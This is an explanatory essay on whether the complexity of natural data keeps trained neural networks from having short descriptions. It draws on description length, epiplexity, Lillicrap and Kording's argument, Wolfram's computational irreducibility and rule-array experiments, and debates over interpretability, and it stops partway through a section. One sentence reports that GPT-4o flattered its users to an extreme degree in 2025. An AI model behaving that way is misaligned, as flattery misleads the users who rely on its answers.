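# Whether the complexity of natural data makes trained neural networks incompressible

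## What it means for a trained network to be compressible

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph or a sentence enters as a row of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer gives the output, which for a language model is a probability for every word that might come next. The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them automatically. For each example, the program measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes all of those changes. After many millions of repetitions, the network predicts well.

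Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Researchers disagree about whether a description of the trained network has to be that long. Some argue that a network that fits the world well must be about as complicated as the world, so no short account of its workings can exist. Others argue that natural data (text, images and other records of the world that no known short rule generates) have simple structure, that networks learn it, and that much of the apparent complexity is avoidable. Both sides make their case in terms of compression, and they disagree partly because the word covers at least four different claims, which take a little theory to tell apart.

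### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

An object's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down so that someone else can reconstruct it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly just contains the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, so a code that uses fewer bits for 0s than for 1s can compress it to roughly 7,200 bits.

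The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with no limit on how long the program runs. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed constant, so the choice of language matters little for large objects. The first million digits of π have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, even though they seem patternless, because a short program computes them.

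*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. Nearly all the functions that a large network could compute therefore have no short description. But training does not pick functions at random, so trained networks may well be among the exceptions.

Anyone who produces a shorter description of a network has shown that it is compressible, but nobody can prove that no short program outputs a particular network several gigabytes in size. No program can find the shortest program for every object, and any formal system of mathematics has a ceiling above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of any specific string, although nearly all strings have complexity above it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the ceiling at a few thousand bits on typical machines.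 The case for incompressibility therefore has to rest on something else, such as knowledge of where the data came from. If an experimenter draws n bits at random and a network reproduces them all, the chance that some description of the network is more than c bits shorter than n is below 2^−c, up to a small constant in the length. This argument doesn't extend to natural text, because nobody knows its source that well.

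### Two-part codes, a coin and a table of facts

A sequence of fair coin flips has close to the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length, though it contains nothing to learn. The measure counts structure and randomness together, a complaint that *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) traces back to Kolmogorov himself. His remedy, which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) sets out, was to describe an object in two parts, one for its structure and one for the rest. A random string then has high complexity but an empty structural part, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains.

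The practical version is the two-part code. It first states a model H and then states what the model leaves unpredicted in the data D, so that its total length is

L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H).

The less probable an outcome is under the model, the more bits it takes to encode. The minimum description length principle says to choose the model that minimizes the total bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with it. Grünwald's example is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the time each fall took. A short code for the times gives the coefficients of Newton's law and then the small deviations from it.

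Suppose now that the data are a million flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Recording each head takes 0.515 bits and each tail 1.737 bits, or about 881,000 bits in all. No encoding will reduce that by much. But the model is one number, 0.7, and about ten bits specify it as precisely as a million flips can support. Ten million flips would take ten times as many bits to record, and the model would hardly grow. So data can be mostly unpredictable and still add very little information to the model.

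Compare a table of 10,000 unrelated 20-bit facts, such as a random number between one and about a million for each of 10,000 people. Suppose the data consist of questions about these people with the correct answers, and each person comes up 50 times. With a model that lacks the table, encoding each answer takes 20 bits, for a total of 10 million. A model that contains the table can predict every answer, so only the table's 200,000 bits are needed. Since the facts are unrelated, no rule shortens the table, and the model has to store all 200,000 bits.

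The individual facts are as random as the coin flips, but they belong in the model because they recur. If each person came up only once, the table would save nothing, and the shortest code could leave the facts in the second part with the coin flips. So an argument that a network must be large because the world is messy also has to assume that the same messy details recur.

A network need not keep to this economy. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, discuss image classifiers that reach 100% accuracy on training labels that are pure chance. No code can compress such labels, so those networks hold bits that the best two-part code had no reason to put in a model. The same paper shows how much depends on the choice of code. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and that only Alice has the labels. Sending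 the labels with no model takes 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network first, at 32 bits per weight, takes more than 8.6 million bits before the first label goes out. In the method that works best, called prequential coding, Alice sends a few labels, both of them train the same network on those, Alice uses the network's predictions to shorten the next batch, and so on. Bob ends up with all the labels and a trained network that is right 99.5% of the time, for 4,100 bits. (Bob had the images for free, and a description from nothing would have to include them.)

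It is harder to say how many of the 4,100 bits describe the network. The usual estimate subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the finished network. Finzi and colleagues use this estimate but concede that it is not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that, for a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly, the difference is on average an upper bound on the description length of the weights, given the inputs and the training procedure.

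### Structural information and the time limit

Two-part codes as stated so far let the model run for as long as it likes. Finzi and colleagues add a clock. Take the data X as a random draw from some source, and fix a time limit T. Consider every program P that can, within T steps, both generate samples and compute the probability of any given outcome. Among these, let P* be the program that minimises

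|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data given the program. The structural information in X is |P*|, which the paper calls epiplexity, a word it coins. The time-bounded entropy is E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], which measures the part of the data that an observer with that much time cannot predict. The million coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about 881,000 bits and almost no structural information. The answers to the repeated questions have about 200,000 bits of structural information and almost no time-bounded entropy.

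Pseudorandom numbers show why a measure of complexity needs a time limit. A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed recipe to stretch a short random seed of, say, 256 bits into perhaps a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. (Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.) Without a time limit, a very short program can model the output perfectly. It computes the probability of any million-bit string by running the recipe on all 2^256 seeds and counting the matches, and the data then take 256 bits to encode. Under any realistic time limit that program is too slow, and the observer can do no better than treat the output as coin flips, which take a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove this for observers whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. For n bits of output, the time-bounded entropy lies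 between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and the structural information is at most c + nε, where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage a fast test may have over guessing. Kolmogorov complexity, which has no time limit, stays near 256 bits plus the length of the recipe. A trained network has limited time, so a measure that treats this output as simple understates how unpredictable it is to the network.

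A time limit can also make the model larger, so a large model can come from a very simple source. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess without human games, from only the rules and a training algorithm, both short. Its weights take up megabytes. An observer with unlimited time would not need them because it could work out every move from the rules, but a player that has to move within seconds needs stored results from earlier computation.

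Nobody can search all programs for P*, so Finzi and colleagues use trained networks to estimate the two quantities for text, images and cellular automata (rows of cells that a fixed rule updates). They prove that data with large structural information exist, but the proof guarantees only that structural information can grow with the logarithm of the data's size. Any claim that natural data hold much more than that rests on measurement.

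### Four claims under one word

Someone who says that a trained network is compressible may mean any of these:

- Its weights fit in a smaller file.
- A smaller network does the same job.
- A much shorter program computes the same function.
- A person can follow a short account of how it works.

In the everyday sense, a trained network is compressible if its weights can be stored in a much smaller file. Networks usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight, and *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rounding methods reduce this to 4 bits or fewer with a minor loss of performance. A much smaller file always gives a much shorter program, made up of the file and the code that unpacks it and runs the network. But a much shorter program that produces the same outputs doesn't always give a much smaller file of the weights, because the weights also record details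 that don't affect the output. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, yet recording the order of 1,000 such units takes about 8,500 bits.

A much smaller network that does the same job also gives a much shorter program for that job, provided that each of its weights takes no more bits. It does not make the original network's file smaller, because the original weights are unchanged. Similarly, being able to store a network in a small file does not provide a smaller network. Qiu and colleagues describe a network with billions of weights trained on only a few examples. The random starting weights can be generated from a short seed, so the seed, the examples and the training code are enough to reconstruct the whole network. Yet the weights of such a network are typically neither mostly zero nor reducible to a few independent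 directions, which are the regularities engineers use to shrink networks.

In practice, rounding the weights or training a smaller copy changes the outputs slightly, so either method produces a shorter program for nearly the same function. A claim that the network is compressible has to include how closely the outputs match and on which inputs.

A short program does not guarantee a small network either, because the program may take far longer to run. One short program that produces AlphaZero's weights reruns the training, which took thousands of hours on specialised processors. For a network trained on photographs, this approach shortens the description much less, since the program has to contain the photographs. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and asks whether a description of how vision works must include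 all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

If an account that a person can follow is complete enough to predict a network's outputs, a programmer could write it out as code, so it implies a short program. An account that gives only the gist implies a short program for a rough approximation of the network. But a short program may not be one that a person can follow. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that networks for ImageNet do not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and that the compressed versions are not "in any meaningful sense human understandable". People often assume that a short program does imply an understandable account. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) encourages this assumption by treating interpretability as analogous to the Kolmogorov complexity of a model.

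In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) split the length of an explanation into two parts. The first is the length of a description of the network's components and how they connect, which depends only on the network. The second is the length needed to relate those components to concepts the reader already has, which varies with the reader. A rewrite that shortens the first part may lengthen the second, for example by replacing components that match human concepts with ones that do not. It improves the explanation only if the first part shrinks by at least as much as the second grows. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues expect both parts to shrink together in most cases, but this rests on what they label a conjecture, that the important behaviour of a capable system is mostly of a kind people can understand.

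Description length can also measure the wrong thing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that breaks a network's weights into pieces and looks for the fewest pieces that matter on each input. The paper warns that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation they carry out. At the other extreme, a list of a component's output for every possible input is complete and correct, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) counts it as zero understanding of how the component works.

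Even a short, readable program that reproduces a network's outputs may not explain how the network works, because it may use a different method. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish an explanation that matches a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps match the network's own. For example, two programs can sort the same lists, one by swapping neighbouring items and the other by splitting and merging, and a description of either would predict every output of both.

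## The view that a complicated world must leave complicated weights

Lillicrap and Kording use tic-tac-toe and Go to introduce the idea that only some skills compress. A player who follows three rules cannot lose at tic-tac-toe, although the game can go in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows a comparable list of rules for Go. They put the number of possible games of Go above 10^(10^48), and the number of reasonably likely ones at perhaps 10^1600, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. Advice that rules out half of those likely games is almost no help, because the number left is still astronomical. They also describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small set of rules, the ones left out still carry a lot of information about how to play better.

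When the usefulness of rules has a heavy tail, a short account of them can leave out much of their benefit. If a million rules contribute to good play, and the k-th most useful contributes in proportion to 1/k, then the first ten supply 20% of the benefit and the first thousand supply 52%. The other 48% comes from the remaining 999,000 rules, each of which contributes very little.

For object recognition, the example is balloons. Adults know that balloons consist of rubber or aluminium foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. People do not have this knowledge at birth, and they have similar knowledge about each of the roughly 30,000 kinds of object they can recognise. Lillicrap and Kording write that much of the world consists of "peculiarities which are obviously incompressible". Their argument can be set out in four premises:

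1. Most of the information in a working model comes from the world.
2. That information is largely incompressible.
3. A model that leaves much of it out therefore performs worse.
4. People need a compact description of a system in order to understand it.

If all four hold, studying the weights of a network that does a complicated task well will never lead anyone to understand the network. The paper's own conclusion is weaker. It says that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, or prove that none exists. But it sets a demanding standard for such a language, which would have to let a programmer write a strong Go player or image recogniser directly, without training.

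Lillicrap and Kording think people can understand how such a network comes about. The papers on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, describe the source of the data or the task, then the architecture (how the layers connect), the loss and the learning rule in a few equations. Someone with this recipe can vary it and apply it to new problems, but the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the original task. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists, too, ask how the brain learns to work before they ask what each connection does.

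### Related arguments about rules and data

Other researchers have reached similar views in different ways. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of attempts to build human knowledge into AI systems. The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that engineers should build in only the general methods that can capture this complexity.

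Sutton's advice is about what to put into a system before training, and the history supports it better than it supports the claim about minds. Hand-written rules may lose because the right rules are endless, or because their writers chose the wrong ones and a learning algorithm found better rules that are still fairly simple. Sutton says that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, and certain kinds of invariance. Engineers built these in, and they reflect short, general facts about images.

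In an older argument, based on language, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) pointed out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They expected theories of language to stay complex and advised their colleagues to rely on data instead. Translation systems of the time were mostly large tables of memorised phrases, and engineers added general rules only where these worked better than memorisation, such as for dates. Discarding rare events was almost always a mistake, because together they make up much of the data on the web.

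Halevy and colleagues made a claim about what works and said little about whether anyone can understand the result. Part of the claim is out of date. They expected abstract representations with no counterpart in ordinary words to be hard to learn and to lose information, yet neural networks, which learn such representations, have since replaced the phrase tables. But the evidence that rare cases matter doesn't depend on phrase tables, and it supports the heavy tail better than the example of Go does.

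Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, go further and argue that a network may contain no general rules even when the data follow one. They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, with x between −5 and 5. The network did as well as the curve's one-parameter formula on new points in that range, but failed on points outside it, out to −15 and 15. They then replaced the curve outside the original range with a random walk, a line that wanders by chance, and trained the same network on 30,000 points from −15 to 15. This time it predicted new points accurately across the full range. In their view, both artificial networks and brains work by "direct fit", sampling the world densely and handling each new case by its closeness to past ones.

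This experiment counts against inferring a complicated world from complicated weights. The network used 180,600 weights to fit a sine curve, which is about as simple as data can be. One line of code would come close to reproducing the network's outputs within the training range, but not outside it, where the network no longer follows the curve.

Even so, Hasson and colleagues reach a position close to that of Lillicrap and Kording, whom they cite. They call networks "glass boxes" because every weight can be inspected, and they say that people who call them black boxes do so only because they assume a network must have learned rules a person could read. They propose to explain networks by their architectures, learning rules and objectives, much as a few principles of evolution account for all living things. But they admit that evolutionary theory cannot easily predict an organism's form from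 its environment. Similarly, explaining a network by its training may account for why such networks work, but it doesn't let an engineer predict what a particular network will do with an unusual input.

### Where the information comes from

Premise 1 fits photographs and text much better than it fits Go. The rules of Go are short, and DeepMind's later Go programs learned by playing against themselves, so hardly any of the information in their weights came from a complicated world. Like AlphaZero's chess weights, these weights are large because a player has no time to work everything out from the rules. Go is therefore evidence that a good network may have to be big, but not that the complexity of the world is the reason.

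The number of possible games is also weak evidence of how complicated a game is to describe or play well. Tic-tac-toe has a quarter of a million possible games but only three rules. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps grow, but one short rule is enough to win from every winnable position. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and always leaves an even number of 1s in each column.

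This view rightly assumes that what a network trained on natural data knows about the world comes from that data. Training begins with random weights and a short program, so anything in the network that is specific to balloons, for example, must have come from the data. A similar argument applies to the brain. Lillicrap and Kording take 6 billion bits as an upper limit on the information in human DNA, and Hasson and colleagues count over 100 trillion adjustable connections between neurons. The genome can therefore supply at most 0.00006 bits per connection. Experience and chance must determine the rest, and chance may account for a lot of it. Random detail takes up bits without recording anything about the world, so the size of a brain or a network doesn't measure how much it has learned.

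### Whether a task needs the complicated part of the world

A complicated world can still contain simple tasks. Lillicrap and Kording themselves give the example of the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head turns. Even in a crowded market full of detail, the reflex only has to turn the eyes against the movement of the head.

The information a network must take from the world depends on its objective. Hasson and colleagues describe FaceNet, a face-recognition network that reduces each photograph from 145,200 numbers to 128. Its training rewards it for placing photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart, so it can discard lighting, angle and background. They add that 10,000 photographs of faces can be divided into two groups in 2^10,000 ways, but that only a few of these, such as a division by age, are useful. Even Halevy and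 colleagues, who stress the messiness of language, remark that people care to make only a finite number of distinctions.

This does not make FaceNet simple, since it uses 140 million weights to turn the photograph into the 128 numbers. But it does show that getting from "the world is complicated" to "this task is complicated" takes a separate argument for each task. That argument is easy to make for a general language model, because it has to predict the next word in any text, and almost any fact about balloons will change the odds in some sentence. Lillicrap and Kording similarly say that a system with a broad range of skills should be less compressible than one that only plays Go. The premise is therefore stronger for the language models that most people now want to understand than for narrow systems.

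How much incompressible information there is remains unclear. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people know possibly megabytes about each kind of object, and certainly more than a few bytes. At ten bytes each, 30,000 kinds of object come to 300 kilobytes. At one megabyte each, they come to 30 gigabytes, which is 100,000 times as much. (For language, they cite an estimate of over a megabyte in total.)

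Some of the information must also be compressible, because networks succeed on cases that were not in their training data. After training on photographs of 8 million people, FaceNet reached 95–99% accuracy on standard tests and could also tell apart people who were not among the 8 million. A list of random numbers assigned to half the people in a town would not help anyone guess the numbers assigned to the other half. Hasson and colleagues add that a network that has memorised shuffled labels cannot classify new images, while the same network trained with the correct labels can.

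Facts about balloons are mixed in the same way. Anyone who knows that a balloon is a thin rubber skin full of gas can guess that it stretches and that a pin will burst it, but not what colour the balloons in the song are. Premise 2 is true of the facts that nobody could guess, but a list of examples doesn't show what share of a network's knowledge such facts make up.

### Arbitrary facts and the mechanism that retrieves them

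Even if a large share of the facts a network stores are arbitrary, the way it retrieves them could still be simple. The phrase tables that Halevy and colleagues describe were enormous, and no rule would have generated their contents, but an engineer could explain in a few sentences how a system looked up a phrase. The arbitrariness of the facts in a table sets a minimum length for the table, but not for the code that finds an entry, which is tiny however long the table is.

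Lillicrap and Kording similarly propose splitting the description of the brain into compact principles (the learning rule) and incompressible data (the experience). They hope that people can understand how the brain turns the data into computation. A researcher could try to divide a trained network in the same way, separating a method of retrieval from the stored facts.

Whether a network's facts can be separated from its methods is an empirical question. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping them separate, and one fact may affect weights in many places. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, discusses work that traced knowledge about Paris to a particular layer of a language model. That work used causal tracing, which involves changing a network's internal values and observing which changes affect the answer. The review cautions that such a finding can identify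 one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same answer, so it's hard to tell whether the layer is sufficient or is one of several mechanisms involved.

I expect the division to work better for facts than for skills, because facts of one kind, such as the capitals of countries, can share a format and a method of retrieval.

The rules of good play in Go may share no underlying pattern, and if there are a million of them, each may need its own explanation.

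### What compression costs

Lillicrap and Kording supported premise 3 with their 2019 figure of about 100,000 free parameters for compressed ImageNet networks. The figure came from several methods of shrinking networks, including distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Lillicrap and Kording qualified it with a "though see" citation of Zhou and colleagues, who compressed ImageNet networks to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new images.

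The figure was never a firm lower bound, and it supports the other side almost as well. The original networks had millions of weights, so a copy with 100,000 has lost at least nine-tenths of them. The number of weights also doesn't determine the number of bits. At 32 bits each, 100,000 weights take 400 kilobytes. Rounded to 4 bits each, they would take 50 kilobytes, though rounding may do more damage in a network that has already lost most of its weights. Premise 3 is plausible only once the redundant bits are gone, and neither the original size of a network nor the 2019 figure shows how many bits would then remain.

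In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a compressed description of a network loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of a network carry out which computations. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by identifying its main features, but think the result will be least reliable in unusual situations, which are often where the risks arise. With the million rules above, a description of the first thousand would cover half of the benefit but none of the rare cases. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how a network usually works, but it is much less useful for ruling out a rare failure.

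### Whether understanding has to be compact

Many people who study understanding accept some version of premise 4. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, in which someone who understands a subject better can produce more information about it from less stored information. Interpretability researchers often aim for brevity too, and Gauderis and colleagues propose using description length to measure how good an explanation is.

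A short description does not guarantee understanding, though. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) considers the objection that a program can compress a text into a .zip file without understanding it, and accepts that a stenographer could copy an astronomer's catalogue in shorthand and know nothing about the planets. For handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier needed only 4,100 bits to encode both the labels and an accurate network, given the images. Yet Lillicrap and Kording say that even networks for this task do not readily compress into a form that people find readable.

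It is also unclear how short an explanation has to be. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil a model of several terabytes into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they say, the model could probably be made far smaller and more efficient. This doesn't follow, because a short description may take far too long to run. A paragraph is also an oddly strict limit. The 1,700-page grammar would come to about five megabytes, and people can still consult it a section at a time. An explanation of that length would be 200,000 times smaller than a one-terabyte model.

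Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of interpretability research. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out a task. The components accounted for the task less well when the researchers changed its format slightly. In 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to describe a network's internal activity with a small number of active features, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

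These results count against the methods, but they would look much the same if a short description existed in terms that nobody had tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes the difficulty to computations spread across many components, and to methods that mostly explain one word of output at a time when the behaviour of interest spans many words. Neither cause has much to do with arbitrary facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, partly because models often keep most of their behaviour after entire layers are removed. If so, much of the network is redundant, which fits poorly with the idea that its size reflects what the task needs.

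Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree with much of the diagnosis. They say the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can measure every weight, and that the data "have defied simple characterization". Like Lillicrap and Kording, they look to the training process for a theory. But they also expect this theory to predict coarse statistics of the finished weights and internal representations, and to help mechanistic interpretability. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

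Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, also makes the comparison with biology in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He replies to the sceptics' claim that explanations of more complex systems must become too complex to be useful. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. The first point doesn't rebut the argument, because Lillicrap and Kording assume complete access to the network and still find no short account of it. The second point is stronger, because biologists have learned a great deal about organisms without a compact description of any whole organism.

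Partial explanations of networks have been useful too. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for finding which features of an image a network responds to, and used it to design a leading ImageNet classifier. Potts cites this as a counterexample to Lillicrap and Kording, who wrote that the methods of 2019 were far from giving practitioners enough understanding to improve their networks. He also says that the discovery of induction heads, components of language models that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of network. He is less confident that partial explanations have been useful for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, no analysis of its circuits helped fix it.

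## The argument from computational irreducibility

Lillicrap and Kording attribute a trained network's complexity to the world it learned from. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who has studied simple programs since the early 1980s, gives a reason for this complexity that would apply even if the world followed short laws. Many simple programs behave in ways that nobody can predict without running them, and he thinks training builds networks largely out of this kind of computation.

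A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much more quickly than running it step by step. The motion of a thrown ball is reducible, because a formula gives the ball's position after two seconds without working through every moment in between. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that the only way to learn the state of an irreducible system after a million steps is to work through the million steps.

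### Rule 30 by hand

Wolfram's usual examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are black (1) or white (0). At every step, the new colour of a cell depends on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The eight outcomes, read as a binary number, give the rule its name. Thirty in binary is 00011110, so rule 30 is:

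| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new cell takes the previous colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the centre cell or the right neighbour was black.

Suppose the first row has a single black cell. The position to its left has the combination 001, the black cell itself has 010, and the position to its right has 100. All three give 1, so the second row has three black cells. In that row, the combinations from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Two more steps done the same way give:

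```
step 0:          1
step 1:        1 1 1
step 2:      1 1 0 0 1
step 3:    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4:  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column so far is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Nobody knows how to find its millionth entry without doing most of the work of filling in the rows above.

Rule 15, by contrast, is reducible, because we can predict its result without running every step. Under this rule, each cell takes the opposite of the colour its left neighbour had one step earlier. Two reversals cancel out, so after two steps each cell has the colour that was two places to its left, and after a million steps it has the colour that was a million places to its left.

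The irreducibility of rule 30 is a conjecture. Wolfram proposed it for most of the rules that produce random-looking or intricate patterns, but Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one elementary rule, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. In a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they add that the definition of irreducibility is loose, because it is hard to compare running times on different kinds of machine and even an irreducible system may allow limited savings. For example, some patterns can't occur under rule 110 once it has run for a while, so after 21 steps a table for updating blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3% of its entries. This reduces the work of simulation by a constant factor, but the work still grows with the number of steps.

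### Slow to predict, short to describe

Irreducibility limits how quickly a pattern can be computed, while compression depends on how short its description can be. After a million steps from a single black cell, the pattern that rule 30 produces is about two million cells wide. A complete description needs only the eight bits of the rule, the starting row, the number of steps (20 bits) and a short program that applies the rule. The pattern therefore has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, however long it takes to compute. By contrast, the table of 10,000 unrelated facts needs a long description, even though looking up a fact in it is quick.

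Irreducibility alone cannot show that a network has no short description. If a network did nothing but run rule 30, a few sentences could fully explain how it worked, but someone who understood them would still have to run the network to find out what it would do. Wolfram's argument is therefore less about how far a network can be compressed than about whether a person can follow how it gets from its input to its output.

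### What ChatGPT's success suggests about language

Wolfram argued in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023) that irreducibility limits what a system can learn. Learning compresses data by using regularities, but no regularity can give the outcome of an irreducible process, because that would be a shortcut and such a process has none. A network could memorise many examples and might pick up a few patterns, but nobody could rely on it for a new case. Wolfram calls the result "an ultimate tradeoff between capability and trainability". The more a system can use irreducible computation, the harder it is to train.

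Wolfram placed ChatGPT far towards the trainable end. Its network had no loops, so information passed once through 96 blocks of layers to produce each word or part of a word. Yet it wrote good essays, which people had assumed to be far beyond computers. He concluded that essay writing was "computationally shallower" than anyone had thought, not that computers had overcome irreducibility. He later wrote that he had quickly suspected that the success of language models strongly hinted at general regularities in language that no one had clearly identified.

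This part of Wolfram's case supports the view that natural data have simple structure, though less than it may seem to. A shallow task needs few steps, but it may still need a lot of stored information, as translation with phrase tables did. The success of the network Wolfram described shows that 96 blocks are enough steps for writing an essay, but the network also had 175 billion weights, so its success doesn't show that language has few regularities.

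Wolfram's own figures do rule out a plain phrase table. English has about 40,000 fairly common words, which make about 60 trillion possible three-word sequences. He puts the text on the web and in digitised books at a few hundred billion words, far too few to estimate how often each three-word sequence occurs, let alone each 20-word sequence. A network that continues unfamiliar passages sensibly must have learned something more general than a list of sequences, but the figures don't show how much shorter this is than a list.

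### Training arrays of simple rules

A year later, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram asked what training puts inside a network and looked for the simplest systems that could still learn. He began with an ordinary network of about 100 weights, trained on a function with a few jumps, and plotted its intermediate values. The plots were hard to interpret even at this size. He then replaced the network with what he calls a rule array.

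A rule array is a grid in which each row is one step in time, as in a cellular automaton. An ordinary cellular automaton uses the same rule everywhere, but each position in a rule array can use either of two rules, such as rule 4 and rule 146. These choices correspond to a neural network's weights. To train the array, a program switches one randomly chosen position to the other rule and runs the array. It keeps the switch unless the result is further from the target than before.

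One target was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and survives for exactly 50 steps before every cell turns white. The program reached this target easily, and different sequences of random switches led to different arrays. A few of the arrays were simple, but most produced a complicated pattern that seemed to die out at the right moment by chance.

A person can build a much neater solution that uses rule 146 only once. Rule 4 makes a cell black only if it was already black and both its neighbours were white, so a lone black cell stays where it is indefinitely. Rule 146 turns a lone black cell white. The solution applies rule 146 to the black cell on the step when the pattern should end, and rule 4 everywhere else. Wolfram reports that random mutation normally doesn't find this solution, although it reliably finds others.

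The neat solution is rare among all possible arrays, which probably explains part of this. Rule 146 would turn either neighbour of the lone cell black, so the cell's position and the two beside it all need the right rule at every step. That fixes about 150 choices over 50 steps, and a random array would get them all right with a probability of about one in 2^150. The training also doesn't favour neat solutions, since any array whose pattern dies at step 50 meets the target.

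Wolfram found the same on other tasks. He trained an array to compute a function, where the position of a black cell in the top row represents the input and the position of a black cell in the bottom row represents the output. After 50,000 mutations, the array's outputs were close to correct, but again he could not identify a mechanism.

Wolfram also trained arrays to compute the outcomes of elementary rules using two logical operations, And and Xor. Rule 30 has a short formula in these operations. The new cell is black if the sum of the left, centre and right cells, plus the product of the centre and right cells, is odd. An array laid out from such a formula is readable, but it is considerably larger than the smallest arrays that compute rule 30, and he saw no obvious structure in those either. Here the smallest arrays are harder to understand than a larger one, so the difficulty of reading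 an array doesn't measure its description length.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were there and fitted. He concludes that nobody should expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He also thinks that requiring machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from irreducible computation and make its successes unlikely.

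### From small arrays to large networks

The experiments support this conclusion only weakly. Wolfram looked at pictures of the arrays and saw no mechanism, but he did not test whether one was there. He describes the processes in the arrays as ones that "we can expect to be computationally irreducible". Irregular pictures are poor evidence of that, because the working for a long multiplication in binary also looks irregular, even though the method can be explained in a few lines.

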